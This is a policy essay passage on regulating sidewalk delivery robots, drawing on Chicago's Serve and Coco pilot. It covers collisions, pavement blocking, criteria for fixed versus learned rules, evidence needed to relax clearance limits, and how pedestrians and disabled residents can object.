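In March 2026, two robots shattered bus shelter glass within a week. According to The Spokesman-Review, Serve's robot drove straight into a side panel in West Town, and Coco's hit a shelter in Old Town two days later. Coco called its crash "isolated" and said it was the first of its kind in over a million miles of deliveries. Both companies were investigating, and the city held them responsible for the repairs. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs to improve.

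The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in almost 30,000 miles on Chicago's pavements in 2025. In one, a man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. If the robot was standing still, it did not break a ban on contact while moving, so a count of violations would omit the incident.

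Complaints then shifted to blocking. In September, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) showed a runner's video of several robots obstructing a pavement, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported residents' frustration with robot "traffic jams". A clearance limit for each robot doesn't prevent this, because ten robots that each leave enough room can block a pavement together. Preventing it requires a fleet-wide rule, such as a maximum number of robots per block.

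By 3 December 2026, Serve was expanding again. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) lists three areas with more than 48,000 residents. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the burden is on those who want the robots to stay.

Other cities have set stricter rules. In December 2017, San Francisco limited delivery robots to tests in areas with few pedestrians, with no more than three per company and nine in the whole city. In December 2021, Toronto's council voted to ban them from pavements and cycle lanes after the city's accessibility advisers raised concerns about disabled and older people. These rules are easy to enforce, but because of them the two cities learned little about how a well-designed robot would behave in a crowd.

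### Criteria for fixing a rule

Whoever decides whether a rule is fixed should mainly consider how severe and irreversible the harm from breaking it could be, whether a machine can measure what the rule forbids, whether the rule holds from place to place, and whether the people at risk can object.

Severity matters because robots improve learned norms by making mistakes. A robot that greets someone too loudly can learn from their reaction, but learning from a collision that breaks an old man's hip doesn't undo the injury. Measurability matters because a safety filter can enforce a rule only if it can measure compliance. Stability determines how widely a rule can apply. A rule that is right in Bonn but wrong in Singapore can still be fixed, but only as a local setting.

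People's ability to object is the easiest consideration to overlook. Learning from feedback works best when the people who bear the burden also give the feedback. Serve's director of government affairs told Block Club Chicago that robot delivery is "not a mandate", and Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026) reports that customers can opt out in the app. Pedestrians, however, can't opt out of meeting a robot on its way to someone else. If only customers rate the service, pedestrians need a written limit to protect them.

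| Behaviour | Possible harm | Can the robot measure it? | Does the rule hold everywhere? | Can those affected object in time? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into people | Severe, sometimes permanent | Yes, through a clearance that grows with speed | Yes | No | Fixed prohibition |
| Blocking the way | Usually mild, but severe if it forces someone into traffic | Yes, through free width and waiting time | Mostly | Rarely | Fixed minimum, with learned manners above it |
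| Passing on the wrong side | Usually mild | Yes | No | Sometimes, by moving over | Local setting |
| Greeting people | Usually mild | Poorly | No | Usually, by walking away | Learned norm, within the contact ban |

The ban on contact is the clearest case for a fixed rule. It meets all four criteria, though an engineer has to choose a version that the robot can guarantee, such as never moving at the moment of contact. A fixed rule can still include written exceptions, such as allowing a handshake with a stationary robot.

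A robot that blocks a pavement may leave a wheelchair user with no way past. Most people can step around it, so they will probably rate the blockage as a small annoyance, and a model trained on their ratings will treat it as one. A fixed rule could forbid a robot to stop for more than 5 seconds where it leaves less than 1.2 m of free width, unless moving would risk hitting someone. A robot 0.6 m wide could then wait only where the pavement is at least 1.8 m wide. On the 1.5 m pavement in the earlier example, it would have to reverse. These numbers are illustrative, and wheelchair users should help to choose them. Where there is more room, the robot could learn where people prefer it to wait.

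Which side a robot passes people on is easy to measure, but conventions differ between countries, so ease of measurement alone is a poor reason to write a passing side into an international standard. Greetings cause little harm, vary between places and depend on tone and timing, so a robot can learn them from people's reactions. If a greeting includes a touch, the contact ban applies to the touch.

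The criteria can also conflict, because a harm may be severe but hard to measure. For example, a robot might startle a person with dementia, who then steps into the road. No sensor can predict that someone will be startled, but an operator can still lower the risk with a measurable fixed rule, such as a maximum speed near a care home or a ban on entering that street. Such harm should not be left to a learned norm just because it is hard to define.

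A cautious regulator using these criteria may fix too many rules. Fixed rules can contradict one another, and a bad one makes every robot repeat the same mistake until someone changes it. Georgia's beep would be expensive to correct if manufacturers had built their warning systems around it. A regulator should therefore fix rules only to prevent significant harm and give each one a review date. But an extra rule mainly burdens companies and their customers, while a missing one may harm someone who had no say in the matter.

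### Turning a learned norm into a fixed rule

A learned norm sometimes proves important enough to become fixed. For example, a robot that has learned to wait at a wide spot when a wheelchair approaches a narrow stretch might still fail to wait in 3% of cases, and those failures justify a written rule.

Engineers would first have to express the norm as a condition the robot can check, such as the earlier rule for entering a stretch narrower than 1.8 m. They would then replay recorded encounters to see how often the condition would have changed the robot's behaviour, and whether it would ever have made things worse, for example by stopping the robot on a crossing. Simulation can add cases missing from the recordings. After a supervised trial, they would put the condition outside the part of the software that learns.

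Someone besides the planner's developers has to approve the result, since the developers may not notice what their data leave out. A safety engineer who doesn't report to the delivery business could approve it on the manufacturer's behalf, and the city could approve it for the places where the rule applies. Both should ask whose behaviour the robot learned from, because turning a norm learned from local recordings into a fixed rule could make a discriminatory habit permanent.

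The approval should also cover the rule's name and version. An investigator who knows that version 3 of the waiting rule was active on a given day can test the robot against that version, whereas a description such as "the robot normally waits" is too vague to test against.

### Relaxing a fixed rule

Loosening a rule should require more evidence than tightening one, because the people who bear the risk usually aren't the ones who benefit. For example, an operator might want to reduce the minimum clearance from 0.5 m to 0.4 m because its robots keep getting stuck. The operator would complete more deliveries, but pedestrians would lose 10 cm of the margin that protects them from the robots' perception errors.

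A large total of encounters without contact can look reassuring while showing very little about the people most at risk. By the rule of three, the operator needs about 3 million encounters without contact to show that the contact rate is below one in a million. Hoodline puts the number of delivery robots in Chicago at about 100. If each passed 500 people a day, they would reach 3 million encounters in 60 days. But if only one encounter in 200 involved a wheelchair user, the total would include just 15,000 encounters with wheelchair users, enough to show a contact rate below one in 5,000 for them. Showing a rate below one in a million for wheelchair users would take almost 33 years.

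Staged tests can fill part of this gap. Wheelchair users and people with white canes or walking frames could meet the robot in narrow places at the reduced clearance, while it moves slowly and someone stands ready to stop it. A few hundred encounters are too few to prove that contact is very rare, but they can reveal frequent faults, such as a detector that fails to recognise a wheelchair footrest.

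A cautious operator would then try the new limit in one district for a fixed period, and return to the old limit automatically unless someone approves an extension. Chicago's whole pilot works this way, ending in May 2027, and the same method would suit a single setting. If contacts or complaints rise, the operator should restore the old limit at once and discuss the cause later.

Who must agree to change a rule depends on where the rule is written. A manufacturer can change a threshold that only its own policy requires. If the threshold is part of a permit, the city has to agree, and if it is in a statute, the legislature has to change the law. In the EU, a change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. An operator that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the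 affected machine. This should discourage a shop or a delivery firm from switching off a limit that slows its robots down.

Changes to a rule's effect that nobody decided to make are harder to control. When a manufacturer retrains the detector that feeds its safety filter, the written limit stays at 0.5 m, but the robot may come closer to people whom the new detector recognises later than the old one did. Whoever approves the rule should therefore also approve changes to the components it depends on, and repeat the tests after each change.

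### What people on the pavement can do

A bystander who objects to a robot's behaviour first has to find out whose robot it is. Florida and Washington, D.C., require contact details on the robot, and Florida also requires a unique number. China's ministry has proposed an identification code for every robot, according to IT之家, and a platform for humanoids had registered more than 28,000 of them by May 2026. A printed plate is of little use to a blind person or to someone the robot has just driven past. A city could also require a telephone line that identifies the robot from the time and place of the encounter.

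A complaint to the company may lead to compensation, as it apparently did for the man who tripped in Chicago, but the company decides whether to change the planner. Courts can force a change, but usually only over harm that the law already recognises. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reported two class actions that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric data. People who merely dislike how the robots move would struggle to find an equally clear legal basis for a lawsuit.

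Petitions and surveys are better at influencing politicians than at changing software. Chicago's residents obtained a cap in one ward, and the council's decision before May 2027 gives them another opportunity. Besides asking for a yes or no, they could ask for a minimum free width, a maximum waiting time, a cap on robots per block, and published counts of how often robots break each of these rules.

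Disabled people need a role before that stage, because they encounter failures that other testers don't. A company can pay them to test its robots and rate recorded encounters, and can report their ratings separately so that the majority's approval doesn't hide their objections. A permit could go further and require a panel of disabled residents to test and approve each major update on a real pavement. If a wheelchair user on the panel had to leave the pavement to get past the robot, the company couldn't deploy the update in the city until it had fixed the problem.
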